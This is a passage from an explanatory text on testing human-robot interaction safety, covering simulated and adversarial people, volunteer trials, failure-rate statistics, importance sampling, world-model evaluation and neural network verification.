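The searches described so far mostly varied objects that don't move on their own, such as a lamp or a bottle, but a person reacts to the robot. If the example robot hesitates while handing over the cup, the owner may lean forward to take it, and the robot then has to respond. People also differ in size, speed and patience. Testers cannot expose volunteers thousands of times to a robot with unknown faults, so they run most of these tests with simulated people, who are useful only if they behave enough like real ones.

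### Stand-ins for people

The simplest way to simulate a person is to replay a recording of one. HandoverSim, a simulator for robots that take objects from people, replays real people's hand movements, according to *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025). The movements are realistic, but the hand follows its recorded path even if the gripper gets in the way.

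A goal-directed model can react. It gives the simulated person an aim, such as reaching the cup, and calculates how much each possible movement would help. The person usually chooses well but sometimes makes a mistake:

probability of a movement ∝ e^(β × value of the movement)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how reliably the simulated person chooses the best movement. If reaching for the cup has a value of 1 and reaching past it has a value of 0, a person with β = 0 is equally likely to do either. The person reaches for the cup 88% of the time with β = 2, rising to 99% with β = 5. These errors are random, but real people's mistakes often have a cause, such as misjudging where the robot is going.

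Some simulated people learn to copy how real people move. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) describes one that learned from motion-capture recordings and can still react to a robot that helps it move around. Many earlier simulated patients barely moved, so tests with them could not show how a robot responds when someone suddenly pulls away.

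Testers can also use reinforcement learning to train an adversarial person, whose aim is to make the robot fail.

### Failures that no real person would cause

An adversarial simulated person who can move in any way can defeat almost any robot, for example by diving under its moving arm. Developers learn little from such failures, because hardly anyone would move that way and no robot could prevent them. Limiting the simulated person to small departures from normal movement does not solve the problem. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) points out that a robot may fail after a small unnatural movement and still cope with a large natural one.

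They therefore measured how much harm a simulated person can do at every level of naturalness. In their test, a robot arm scratches an itch for a seated person, and only the person knows where the itch is. Both earn a reward when the robot scratches the right place and lose some when it touches the body elsewhere. The robot's policy succeeded almost every time with the simulated person it had trained with. A program called RIGID then trained new simulated people to maximise

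−(robot's reward) − λ × (difference from normal behaviour)

With λ (lambda) at zero, the person only tries to make the robot fail. With a very large λ, the person moves almost exactly like the original one. RIGID tries many values in between.

To measure the difference, a neural network called a *discriminator* learns to distinguish the original person's movements from the adversarial ones. Naturalness is the share of adversarial movements that the discriminator misclassifies as the original person's.

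He and colleagues plotted each simulated person on a chart, with naturalness on one axis and the robot's loss of reward, scaled from 0 to 1, on the other. The outermost points form the *natural-adversarial frontier*, where a person cannot reduce the robot's reward further without moving less naturally. A smaller area under this line generally means a more robust robot, although a robot with a small area can still react dangerously to one natural movement.

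They found many failures at naturalness values between 0.4 and 0.8. They also compared four ways of training the robot:

| Training | Area under the frontier | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| With randomised human behaviour | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns from a range of human behaviours | 0.668 | 95% |
| Ordinary, then retrained on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 100% |

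The paper says existing methods improve robustness, but PALM did worse than ordinary training on this measure. Retraining gave an encouraging result, but RIGID was used both to find the failures for retraining and to measure the improvement, so the gain may not extend to failures that RIGID cannot find.

Eight newcomers then used the robot in virtual reality, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make it fail. At the same level of naturalness, none of them did as much harm as RIGID's simulated people. The researcher also found the policy with the larger area easier to break, and made the robot rotate unstably just by stretching out an arm.

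The main weakness is that "natural" here means similar to another simulated person. The discriminator also scores each moment separately, so a series of normal postures could pass even in an order that no real person would follow. Training the discriminator on recordings of real people would help with the first problem.

### Sharing control and sharing a table

In shared control, a person steers the robot and its software helps. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a robot arm that a user guides with a joystick towards one of two bottles. The software predicts which bottle the user wants and moves the arm towards it. Their search varied the positions of the bottles and added errors of up to 5 centimetres at five points on the user's path. It kept the slowest run for each combination of bottle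 spacing and user error. After 10,000 runs, it had covered 63% of these combinations, compared with 48% for random testing.

The arm sometimes went to the wrong bottle when the user steered badly. But it also failed when one bottle stood behind the other, even when the user steered almost perfectly towards the one at the back. The arm stopped at the front bottle and stayed there because the software had overestimated the probability that the user wanted the nearest bottle, and its own command cancelled out the user's. Changing one part of the software's cost formula fixed the problem. A real user could also have freed the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, so the simulated user's gentle steering contributed to the failure.

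Fontaine and Nikolaidis also tested software that blends the user's command with the robot's. If the user steered around one side of an obstacle and the robot chose the other, the blended command could drive the arm into the obstacle. They reproduced some of the scenarios from their searches on a real arm with a real joystick.

In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) simulated a person labeling packages while a robot stamps others at the same workplace. Because a run can take minutes, they used a neural network's predictions to choose which scenes to run. In one failure, the robot wrongly predicted that the person would go elsewhere, headed for the same package and had to turn back. In another, it predicted correctly but moved its arm close to its joint limits and had to stop to plan a new path. The search also exposed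 errors in the simulator, which treated some places as out of reach although the real arm could reach them.

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four failures on a real robot arm, with a person copying the simulated person's movements. This is good evidence that the failures can happen, but not that people often move that way. The team did not let volunteers interact freely with the robot, because such failures are so rare that the study would have needed a very large number of participants.

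### People written by language models

A language model can give simulated people reasons for what they do. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 3.7 Flash how people with 600 fictional personal profiles would each react to a robot in eight situations. A formula turned the answers into seven numbers, including walking speed and preferred distance from the robot. The simulated pedestrians then met a wheeled robot in 7,488 runs, which covered three navigation programs.

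The researchers repeated the test for 202 of the profiles, changing only that the person now had a deadline. The deadline reversed 22% of the comparisons of which program delayed pedestrians less, but only 9% of the comparisons of which program got the robot to its destination faster. A developer who tests with relaxed pedestrians could therefore choose a program that works badly at rush hour. The program designed to give way early hit pedestrians most often, in 5.4% of runs, compared with 2.6% and 2.1% for the other two.

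These percentages depend heavily on how the simulator moves people. In a smaller comparison, replacing the model of pedestrian movement increased the reversals in pedestrian delay from 10.5% to 35.2%. Tan and colleagues did not calibrate their pedestrians against real ones, so their results are stronger evidence that testers should vary the simulated people than that any particular program is best.

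Language models can also search for failures. In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked with the manufacturer PAL Robotics. They gave GPT-4.1 a warehouse map, the robot's route and a requirement that the robot should meet. The model then wrote tasks and walking routes for two simulated workers to try to make the robot violate that requirement, and revised them after each simulation based on the results. When the requirement was to avoid collisions, the robot caused an average of 4.0 collisions with this feedback, compared with 1.1 without it, across five routes. Feedback made the task descriptions more varied, but the movements in the simulator became less varied. The search scored each run by the robot's average distance from the nearest object, which can hide a brief near miss that the minimum distance would show.

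A robot can also become too used to one simulated partner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), two players controlled by reinforcement learning completed a joint task in all ten runs, but the pair failed every time when a language model replaced one of them. Varied partners help only if they are also realistic. *PACT* (2026) checks that its ten simulated household members behave differently from each other, but unrealistic members could also pass this check.

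Some of the most direct comparisons between simulated and real people come from text conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the real ones, and they objected less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated customers overstated AI agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Tests of a home robot that takes spoken requests could have the same problem, although these studies did not involve movement. If the simulated owners always explain clearly what they want, testers will not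 find out how the robot responds to incomplete instructions.

### Requirements that are hard to write down

A search program can check whether the arm pressed on a person's hand with more than 140 newtons, but it can't directly check whether the person felt comfortable. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* points out that a robot has to seem safe as well as be safe, which may require it to keep a larger distance from people. A rehabilitation robot has to keep a patient upright without helping so much that the patient gets no exercise. People also become less careful as they get used to a machine, so a model of how they behave on the first day may be wrong a month later.

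Testers can sometimes replace a vague aim with something they can count. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) examines what a robot does when a pedestrian pauses. Human operators steering the robot waited correctly in 82% of cases and intruded on the pedestrian in 16%. The navigation models typically gave up too early or kept moving forward. Developers can use the operators' results as a more realistic target than perfection.

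Misunderstandings are fairly easy to measure, for example as the share of runs in which the person and the robot reach for the same object. Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its performance justifies. Testers could measure it by having the robot deliberately bring volunteers the wrong medicine box, with harmless contents, and counting how many notice. They would never find this problem with a simulated person who always checks the label.

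Average results can hide serious problems for children and for frail or disabled people. Suppose a robot lets go of a cup half a second after it feels a pull, but 5% of users need longer to close their fingers. If it drops the cup in 60% of handovers to them and 1% of handovers to everyone else, the average drop rate is only about 4%. Testers therefore need a separate failure rate for each group, as well as models that suit each group's bodies and movements. Tan and colleagues included people who need mobility support, but represented every pedestrian as a disc, without the shape of a wheelchair or walking frame. Simulated children need different behaviour as well as smaller bodies, since children may run at the robot, climb on it or put a hand in its gripper to see what happens.

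### Trials with dummies and volunteers

A dummy with sensors can measure the force and pressure of a blow that would be too dangerous to try on a person, and testers can repeat the blow exactly. But a dummy does not flinch, grab the robot's arm or misunderstand what the robot is about to do. Testers need volunteers to study these reactions, at speeds and forces that the dummy tests have already shown to be acceptable.

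*R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of handing objects to people. It tested the methods first in simulation, with a hand that stayed still, and then in 600 handovers to 30 volunteers, who also rated how safe they felt on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success with volunteers | Unsafe contact in simulation | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
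| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 73.3% | 6.3% | 3.7 |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 56.7% | 3.6% | 2.4 |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 63.3% | 6.6% | 2.9 |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 2.8 |

The best method in simulation was also the best with volunteers, but a random guess would pick it one time in four. The method that ranked second in simulation came last with volunteers. Three methods did better with real people than in simulation, partly because the volunteers turned their wrists to take the object. Contact-Handover had the fewest unsafe contacts in simulation, yet people rated it the least safe. Its gripper often covered the part of the object they wanted to hold, and the simulation's safety check did not count this.

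Simulated people who move too little can also make a robot look better than it is. In *GenPHRI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to create 50 simulated care scenes from written descriptions. They trained policies for two of the tasks, wiping the back and legs and scratching a forearm, and tested them on 12 volunteers. When wiping, the robot reached 86% of the target spots in simulation and 80% on the volunteers. When scratching, it reached 92% in simulation and 79% on the volunteers. If the person moved the arm during scratching, the robot still reached 92% in simulation but only 63% on the volunteers.

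Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the simulator counted a spot if the tool came within 2 centimetres, while the real test required contact. This difference in scoring does not explain why movement mattered only with real people. That was probably because the simulated arm moved by just 2 to 3 centimetres, while the volunteers chose how far to move theirs. The volunteers were aged 18 to 35, so the trial provides little evidence about older patients with stiff joints or fragile skin.

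Volunteers can also act as opponents. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot played an attack-and-defence game against a person who used tactics that were not in the robot's training. One of the comparison policies broke the safety rules every time it attacked, but never when it defended, only because it then moved passively across the field and did not challenge the human attacker.

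Most such trials take place in laboratories. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies that use language models, lists 58 laboratory experiments and 17 field deployments. Laboratory volunteers know that someone is watching and can stop the robot, so they may behave differently from an owner who is alone with it and has used it every day for a year.

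## Estimating how often a robot will fail

A search can show that a robot drops hot tea when the room is dim and the owner moves fast, but a manufacturer also needs to know how often this will happen. The most direct method is to run the robot many times, with each condition occurring as often as it does in homes, and count the failures.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the example robot hands over a cup 20 times without failing. If its true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Even a robot that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of doing this. Statisticians therefore calculate the highest failure rate that would still produce n successes in a row 5% of the time:

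95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For 20 trials, the bound is 13.9%, or about one dropped cup in seven.

| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a robot's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenVLA in which 2,500 rollouts took 100 hours of human work. At that pace, 3,000 trials would take 120 hours. A robot that does 20 tasks a day and fails once in 1,000 tasks would still fail about once every 50 days.

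Trials cannot realistically establish the much lower failure rates that engineers require of an emergency stop. A single robot would have to run for about 340 years without a dangerous failure to show a rate below one per million hours. Engineers can calculate such rates for switches from the known failure rates of their parts, but a learned policy has no such parts.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 300 trials in each of ten homes, the 3,000 trials cover only ten kitchens. Even if the robot works perfectly in all ten, it could fail regularly in up to 26% of homes.

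### Why an update weakens the evidence

Trials of one policy are only indirect evidence about the next version. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested a towel-folding robot at two points in the same training run. The early version succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the later one in 92%. The average error in predicting movements in demonstrations kept out of training fell by only 16%, so it gave little indication of how much the robot's behaviour had changed.

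That change was an improvement, but an update can also make a policy worse, as happened with some of the retrained policies in earlier sections. Strictly, the count of successful trials restarts at zero with each new policy. Earlier trials still help developers choose which scenes to repeat first. They also remain valid if the developers can show that the update changed nothing that affects the robot's movements, for example if it altered only the phone app's colours.

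### Comparing two versions with fewer trials

A manufacturer may first want to know whether the new version is better than the old one. In a conventional test, the testers choose the number of trials in advance and analyse the results once. If they instead check repeatedly and stop as soon as the difference looks convincing, they are more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real one. With five equally spaced checks, the probability of this error rises from 5% to about 14%.

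A *sequential test* allows for repeated checks. The method in Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Binary Success*, called N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ × (new version's score − old version's score))

Scores range from 0 to 1. ξ (xi), also between 0 and 1, sets how much the next pair counts. The testers stop when the evidence reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

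With ξ fixed at 0.5, the evidence is multiplied by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, multiplied by 0.5 whenever only the old one succeeds, and otherwise unchanged. If only the new version succeeds eight times, and the old one never succeeds alone, the evidence reaches 25.6, which is enough to stop.

In the towel test, STEP, an earlier sequential method, needed 19 to 23 trials of each version instead of 50. Small differences need many more trials to detect. STEP could not distinguish success rates of 59% and 68% after 100 trials each.

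Giving partial credit for completed steps can reduce the number of rollouts needed. On five tasks with real robots, the full plan required 500 rollouts. STEP, which records only success or failure, used 376, and N-SCORE with partial credit used 286. An older sequential method used 260 with the same partial scores, so most of the reduction beyond STEP's probably came from the scoring.

But these scores still don't measure harm, and even with a score that does, it is hard to compare how often two versions cause rare injuries. A conventional test needs roughly 18,500 rollouts of each version to reliably distinguish one harmful failure in 1,000 from two in 1,000.

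### Making rare failures common

In a simulator, testers can use *importance sampling*. They draw dangerous conditions more often than these occur in reality, then give each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ N) × sum of p(x) ÷ q(x) over all failed runs

N is the number of runs, p(x) is how often conditions x occur in homes, and q(x) is how often the testers sample them. If the testers sample dark rooms ten times as often as they occur in homes, each failure in a dark room counts as a tenth of a failure.

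Suppose a robot's camera measures the position of the owner's hand with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The robot presses too hard if the error exceeds 4 centimetres to the right, which happens on average 3.2 times in 100,000 runs.

With ordinary random sampling, testers need about 100 failures to estimate the rate with a relative error of 10%, which takes about 3.2 million runs. With importance sampling, they can draw the errors from a bell curve centred at 4 centimetres instead, so that half of the runs fail. The weight of a failure with error x is then e^(8 − 4x). Four runs might give:

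| Error drawn | Result | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 cm | Safe | 0 |
| 4.1 cm | Failure | 0.000225 |
| 4.8 cm | Failure | 0.000014 |
| 5.3 cm | Failure | 0.000002 |

The average is about 6 in 100,000, almost twice the true rate. Four runs are too few, but about 450 are enough for a relative error of 10%.

The estimate can be far too low if the testers don't know about every kind of failure. Suppose the robot also presses too hard when the error exceeds 3 centimetres to the left. The true failure rate is then 138 in 100,000, but a bell curve centred 4 centimetres to the right almost never produces such an error. After 450 runs, the estimate is still about 3.2 in 100,000, which is 44 times too low. The calculated uncertainty is still about 10%, so nothing in the results shows that the estimate is wrong.

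*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) gives the formal condition that q must cover the whole failure region. A bell curve meets this condition because it never reaches zero. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why this is not enough in practice. If q gives too little probability to part of the region, the estimate may collapse or a single run may receive an enormous weight. In the example, one run with an error of 3 centimetres to the left would count as 485 million failures.

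Testers can reduce this risk by drawing some runs from ordinary conditions and others from conditions near every failure that earlier searches found. If 1,000 of 10,000 runs come from ordinary conditions, there is a 74% chance that at least one of those 1,000 reveals the failure on the left.

Another approach, *subset simulation*, estimates the chance of a rare failure from a series of more common events. In the example, 15.9% of errors exceed 1 centimetre to the right. Of those, 14.3% exceed 2 centimetres; of those, 5.9% exceed 3; and of those, 2.3% exceed 4. Multiplying the four shares gives about 3.2 in 100,000, and testers can estimate each share with far fewer runs than they would need to estimate that figure directly. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for systems with several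 separate failure regions.

Methods of this kind also work on commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adaptive stress testing and a related method found failures in a self-driving truck system where ordinary random testing found none. The result is good evidence that such methods can find rare failures, but weaker evidence that they can estimate failure rates accurately.

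### Predicting failures from edited photographs

All of these calculations give the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the real robot. This sim-to-real gap can come from unrealistic pictures or from errors in the physics, such as the wrong friction between a gripper and a cup.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) edits photographs that the robot's cameras took at the beginning of normal runs, instead of simulating the physics. An image-editing model, Imagen 3, makes four versions of each photograph by following a written instruction, such as adding a person near the table. A vision-language model then picks the best version or rejects them all.

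The researchers then measure how unusual the edited photographs are for the policy. The policy converts each picture into a list of numbers, and a program compares this list with those for the most similar training pictures. If the difference is above a threshold, the program flags the picture. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of normal pictures it flags equals the policy's normal failure rate. The prediction for a changed scene is then

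predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited pictures flagged

If the program flags 80 of 100 pictures with blue lighting, for example, the predicted success rate is 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the predictions on two policies that grasp objects, in more than 500 trials on a real robot arm. They tested twelve changes in conditions, including coloured lights, a laptop on the table and a different table height. Both policies normally succeeded about 65% of the time. For one of them, changing the table height by a few centimetres reduced the success rate to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. The method correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more than the person.

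The predicted ranking of the twelve changes correlated with the measured ranking at 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second, where 1 is a perfect match. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. The researchers consider these errors roughly within the noise of about 20 trials per change. That is plausible for the first policy but generous for the second, because chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 9 points.

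They then collected about an hour of new demonstrations under each of the three changes under which one policy was predicted to perform worst: blue light, a blue table and a different table height. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often under these changes, and two to five times as often under other colours of light and table. The researchers did not compare this with training on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so some of the gain may come from having more varied data of any kind.

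The method can only predict the effects of visible changes. It would give the same prediction for an empty teapot and a full one that looks identical, although the full one is heavier and more dangerous. The edits also change the lighting without changing the shadows.

### Simulators and generated video

Other researchers simulate the whole task. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a simulator from a video of a real room that takes two to five minutes to film. A program reconstructs the room in three dimensions, and a conventional physics simulator calculates how things move. Creating a new scene usually takes less than an hour.

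A *world model* instead learns from video to predict what the cameras will see after each movement. The policy uses the predicted images to choose its next movement, and the cycle repeats. No one has to build a three-dimensional scene, but the model may generate physically impossible events.

Developers usually compare simulated and real success rates using a correlation, r, which is 1 when the rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising line. r can be 1 even when the simulated and real rates differ. If three policies succeed in 30%, 40% and 50% of simulated runs and 60%, 75% and 90% of real ones, r is 1, but the simulator underestimates the success rates by 30 to 40 percentage points.

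In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested their own world model and two others on the same tasks. The table also includes results from *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which presents a world model called HF-WM.

| System | What the developers compared | Correlation with real success |
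|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS | Several VLAs in six scenes | 0.90 on average, 0.81 in the worst scene |
| Veo | One policy under different scene changes | 0.86 |
| ProWorld | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | The same 12 combinations | 0.67 |
| Ctrl-World | The same 12 combinations | 0.33 |
| HF-WM | Six policies in 90 sessions each | 0.98 |

HF-WM's task was easier than that of the other world models because it received the whole sequence of movements from each real run. The policy therefore never reacted to a generated picture, so a mistake in one picture could not cause a wrong movement later.

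PolaRiS is a much better guide than LIBERO to how well a policy will perform on a real robot. Jain and colleagues found that nearly all of their policies scored between 90% and 95% in LIBERO, even though some performed well on the real robot and others poorly. But PolaRiS works well only if the developers first train each policy briefly on simulated demonstrations, so the policy they test is slightly different from the one they intend to release.

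The Gemini Robotics Team compared predictions from generated videos with more than 1,600 real trials. The predictions ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded. The team also used generated videos for tests that would be dangerous with people. In one video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand, and the real robot did the same in a test with props. Each video lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

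Other world models make policies look better than they are. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot should have failed to lift a milk carton, but the model showed it succeeding. A likely cause is that most training videos show robots succeeding.

Wang and colleagues added 71 hours of simulated data with many failures to ProWorld's training set. Before this, a line fitted to their results gave a predicted success rate of 18% for a policy that always failed in reality. Afterwards, it gave 11%. This was a large reduction in a dangerous error, but the correlation between predicted and real success rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95.

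Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the movements in successful demonstrations and ran them to see which ones failed. In tests on a real arm, a version of Ctrl-World trained only on successes predicted futures that looked more like success than failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts. Adding the altered movements to its training data reduced this to 10. However, in one set of simulated tasks, similar training of another model increased the share of successful runs that it wrongly predicted would fail, from 31% to 38%.

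World models can also hide how sensitive a policy is to small changes in a scene. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply, for example because an object had moved. In one set of tasks, seven world models understated the change in 95.2% of cases. The paper compared them with a conventional simulator, so the result does not show how large the changes would be on a real robot. It is still a good reason not to rely on generated video to decide how far a camera can safely tilt.

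More realistic pictures may not solve these problems. Ma and colleagues analysed 324,000 short generated segments and found that how faithfully a model followed the robot's movements over a long run mattered more than how realistic its pictures looked.

### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Testers can still use a biased simulator if they measure its bias. In *prediction-powered inference*, they run a small random selection of scenes both in the simulator and on the real robot, and many more scenes only in the simulator:

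estimated success rate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired scenes

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 other scenes, it succeeds 39 times in the simulator and 33 times in reality. Its success rate in those 50 scenes is 12 percentage points lower in reality than in the simulator, so the corrected estimate of its real success rate is 68%.

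The estimate's precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual scenes. If the only disagreements are six scenes in which just the simulated robot succeeded, the standard error is about 4.8 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the 50 real trials alone. But the same totals could come from 16 scenes in which only the simulated robot succeeded and 10 in which only the real one did. The standard error would then be about 10 points, so the testers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

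In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate. Each evaluation combined real trials on 60 other objects, mostly toy food and kitchen items, with simulations of up to 700 more. Adding the simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 18.7 to 16.0 percentage points. Getting the same precision from real trials alone would have taken a third more objects, so the simulations saved about a quarter of the real trials.

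With π0, the saving was about a fifth when simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.59. Tests of π0 from only three starting positions gave a correlation of about −0.05, and the simulations did not help. Running more simulations cannot fix this, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of paired trials.

The statistical guarantee assumes that all the objects come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues had to take the additional simulated objects from a different collection, so their experiment met this condition only approximately.

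Testers may try to save more time by choosing the real trials that seem most informative. Liao and colleagues tried this with a limit of 100 real trials, using a statistical model to select camera positions, table heights and object positions. This can show where a policy is weak, but the simple bounds at the start of this section don't apply, because they require randomly chosen trials.

### When homes differ from the tests

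All of these methods assume that the robot will meet the same mix of conditions in people's homes as in the tests. Running more trials is not a way to check this assumption, because the new trials come from the same mix as the earlier tests.

Even a small difference can matter for rare failures. In the example with the camera error, suppose the standard deviation is 1.2 centimetres in homes instead of 1.0, perhaps because the lighting is worse. The probability of an error above 4 centimetres to the right then rises almost 14-fold, from 3.2 to about 43 in 100,000. A manufacturer could run three million simulations with the original value and get a precise estimate that is far too low.

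Manufacturers can measure lighting, furniture and camera errors in real homes before choosing test conditions. But families who volunteer may have tidier or larger homes than later customers, and owners may become less careful over time.

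## Proving that a failure cannot happen, and guarding what cannot be proved

Trials can show that a failure is rare, but only a mathematical proof can show that it is impossible. For a neural network, the statement to prove usually has this form:

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) stays within a limit.

For example, X could contain every combination of distance and speed that the robot's sensors can report when someone is less than a metre away, and the limit could be an arm speed of 0.5 metres per second. A program called a *verifier* tries to prove the statement. It may instead find a counterexample, an input in X that makes the output break the limit, or run out of time without an answer.

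### A proof about a very small network

Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, simple units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. This network has one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and y must stay below 0.75. There are infinitely many values of x, so nobody can test them all. A verifier can instead use *interval bounds*, which means calculating the range of each part and adding up the highest values.

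| Range of x | ReLU(2x − 1) | ReLU(1 − x) | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.7 |

The bound for the whole range, 0.8, is above the limit of 0.75, so it does not show whether the requirement holds. The output y never reaches 0.8, because the first ReLU is highest at x = 0.6 and the second at x = 0.4, and they cannot both be at their highest for the same x. After the verifier splits the range at 0.5, the bounds for the two halves are 0.6 and 0.7. Both are below 0.75, so the requirement holds for every x in the range.

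The true maximum is 0.6. If the requirement had been that y stay below 0.55, no amount of splitting would have proved it, and trying x = 0.4 would have given a counterexample.

A tighter bound can make splitting unnecessary. Between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, the first ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, which is x − 0.4. Therefore

y ≤ (x − 0.4) + (1 − x) = 0.6

This works better than interval bounds because the formula is written in terms of x, so the two x's cancel. Replacing a ReLU with straight lines in this way is called a *relaxation*.

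In larger networks, the lines leave some slack at each layer, and the slack adds up. Verifiers therefore combine relaxations with *branch and bound*. They calculate a bound, split the problem if the bound is too loose, discard the parts they have proved and repeat on the rest. They can split the input range, as in the example, or split a ReLU into two cases, one where its output is zero and one where it passes its input on. Thirty undecided ReLUs allow up to about a billion combinations, although a good bound can rule out many of them at once.

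### What current tools can prove

Developers of verifiers compare their tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 94% of the questions, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

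The table shows some of its results. The last two rows come from the previous year's competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Disproved | No answer | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to avoid a collision (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 2 minutes |
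| Recognises objects after a tiny camera movement (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 minutes |
| Classifies small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 seconds |
| Classifies photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 | 20 minutes |
| Classifies small photographs (vision transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 | 100 seconds |

The proofs for VGGNet-16 are less impressive than they look, because some of the 18 questions allowed a change to only a single pixel. The vision transformer is about 1,800 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN could not answer 75 of the 200 questions about it. This is partly because the α,β-CROWN team wrote these questions and removed the easiest ones. Transformers also contain several kinds of calculation that are harder to bound than a ReLU. VLAs have the same kind of structure. VLA-0, for example, has 3.75 billion parameters,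 about 27 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 50,000 times as many as the vision transformer.

These proofs also cover narrow ranges. In MetaRoom, a typical camera rotation is 0.00025 degrees, so covering one degree in either direction would take 4,000 separate proofs for each picture. The robots in the earlier tests often failed after rotations of 5 to 15 degrees.

Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a small image classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. It classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was stable for 66.0%. A version trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs of stability for 35.5%.

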